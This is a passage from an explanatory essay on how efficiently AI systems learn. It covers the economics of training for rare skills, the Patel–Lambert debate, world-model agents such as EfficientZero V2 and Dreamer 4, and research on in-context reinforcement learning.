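Patel pointed out that even wasteful training can pay for itself if customers use the skill often enough. If teaching a model a skill costs $10 million, the training costs one cent per use if customers use the skill a billion times, but $10,000 per use if they use it only a thousand times.

By that calculation, training is cheap for standard tax returns, routine contracts and common programming tasks. It is expensive for the publisher's house style from the previous section and for repairs to a machine that only one factory still runs. A system can learn this kind of work only from the prompt or from notes.

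Most jobs contain both kinds of work. Patel thinks that how much of a job slow learners can cover depends on how often it presents problems far from the training data. He thinks software engineers face such problems much more often than bank tellers and travel agents do. He would bet that overall demand for software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in June 2026, when he wrote. AI companies may be able to automate much of an engineer's day without replacing the engineer, though Patel's bet is not evidence that this will happen.

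According to Patel, the companies' plan for the less predictable jobs is to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. One of his readers called this circular. Another replied that a slow learner could discover a faster way of learning, though the search would take a lot of computation. The second reader is right that there is no contradiction, since a slow training process produced a network that learned quickly in the coin-flipping experiments by Ortega and colleagues. But that network only had to learn about coins, while a research system would have to find a method that works for almost anything.

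Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, questioned whether the field should worry about sample efficiency. In a reply on Patel's site, Dwarkesh, he compared the preoccupation with it to building a career on fixing your weaknesses instead of using your strengths. He thought that models built with existing methods would be extremely transformative, while learning as people do might take $100 trillion of research on chips and methods. Patel agreed that companies should keep scaling what works, but defended his question by arguing that the differences between models and people show what researchers still have to solve to reach artificial general intelligence.

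Lambert's argument is about priorities, and it can be right even if everything Patel says about slow learning is true. It is most persuasive for work that many customers share, and less so for work that depends on what one employer, patient or machine is like, because training in advance can't supply facts that don't exist yet.

### Learners that model their environment

Reinforcement learning can work with less experience. Some systems learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action, and use it to plan or to practice on predicted outcomes.

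EfficientZero V2, a system from 2024, learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. It uses its world model to look ahead before acting, and it learns more from old play by reanalyzing it with the improved model. On a scale where a human reference score counts as 1, its median across the games was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. It did badly on some games that require long exploration before any reward. In those games, people benefit from already knowing what keys and ladders are for.

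Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft without playing it during training. The researchers trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then trained the agent entirely inside that model. Dreamer 4 clearly beat earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. A world model given the key presses for only 100 of the hours learned most of what a model learned about the effects of actions when given the key presses for all of them.

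These results are evidence against the idea that neural networks trained by gradient descent must learn slowly. But both systems use more computation to make up for having less experience, and 2,500 hours is still more than a year of full-time work.

Language models don't yet learn this way on any large scale. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains them on real attempts, without a separate world model to simulate the results. Developers have concentrated on mathematics and code, where running a program usually takes less computation and is more accurate than predicting its output. A world model would be more useful where real attempts are slow or expensive, as in negotiating a contract or managing a project, but those settings are also the hardest to model. Atari games have a few controls and a score, whereas a world model for office work would have to predict how colleagues,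 customers and software respond to almost anything the system might write. Nobody has yet demonstrated one that is broad enough.

### Training models to explore

Developers can also use slow reinforcement learning to train a model that then learns quickly from its own actions while its weights stay fixed. The model trains on many different tasks, and its input includes its past actions in the current task and their results. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) reviews this work.

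A choice between two slot machines shows why this can work. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the better machine changes from session to session. In 20 plays, a player who always uses the left machine wins 10 times on average. A player who tries the left machine once, stays if it pays and otherwise switches for good wins about 13.4 times. Training that rewards the total over each session therefore favors the second strategy, which no fixed preference for one machine can match.

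Next-token prediction also rewards a model for adapting to what it has read, as the coin-flipping experiments showed, but the model doesn't choose what it reads. Reinforcement learning can reward actions that are useful mainly for the information they provide, like pressing an unfamiliar key early in a game. This matters for games without instructions, such as those in ARC-AGI-3.

Researchers have trained such learners since at least 2016, on slot-machine problems, simple simulated worlds, visually complex environments and robot benchmarks. In work that Byrnes hesitated to take at face value, Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the actions in recordings of another program's learning. The transformer then improved with experience on slot-machine problems whose best choices were the opposite of those in training, so it couldn't have succeeded by repeating the choices that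 had worked before. This suggests that prediction can produce a model that learns by trial and error if its training data show learning in progress.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang also studied a simplified transformer that estimates future rewards. They proved that one of the weight settings with the lowest training loss makes it carry out a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm as it reads its input. They didn't prove that training always finds that setting, and the problems they studied are far simpler than language. If the results of Raventós and colleagues on number problems carry over, the variety of the training tasks will largely determine which unfamiliar tasks such a model can explore well.
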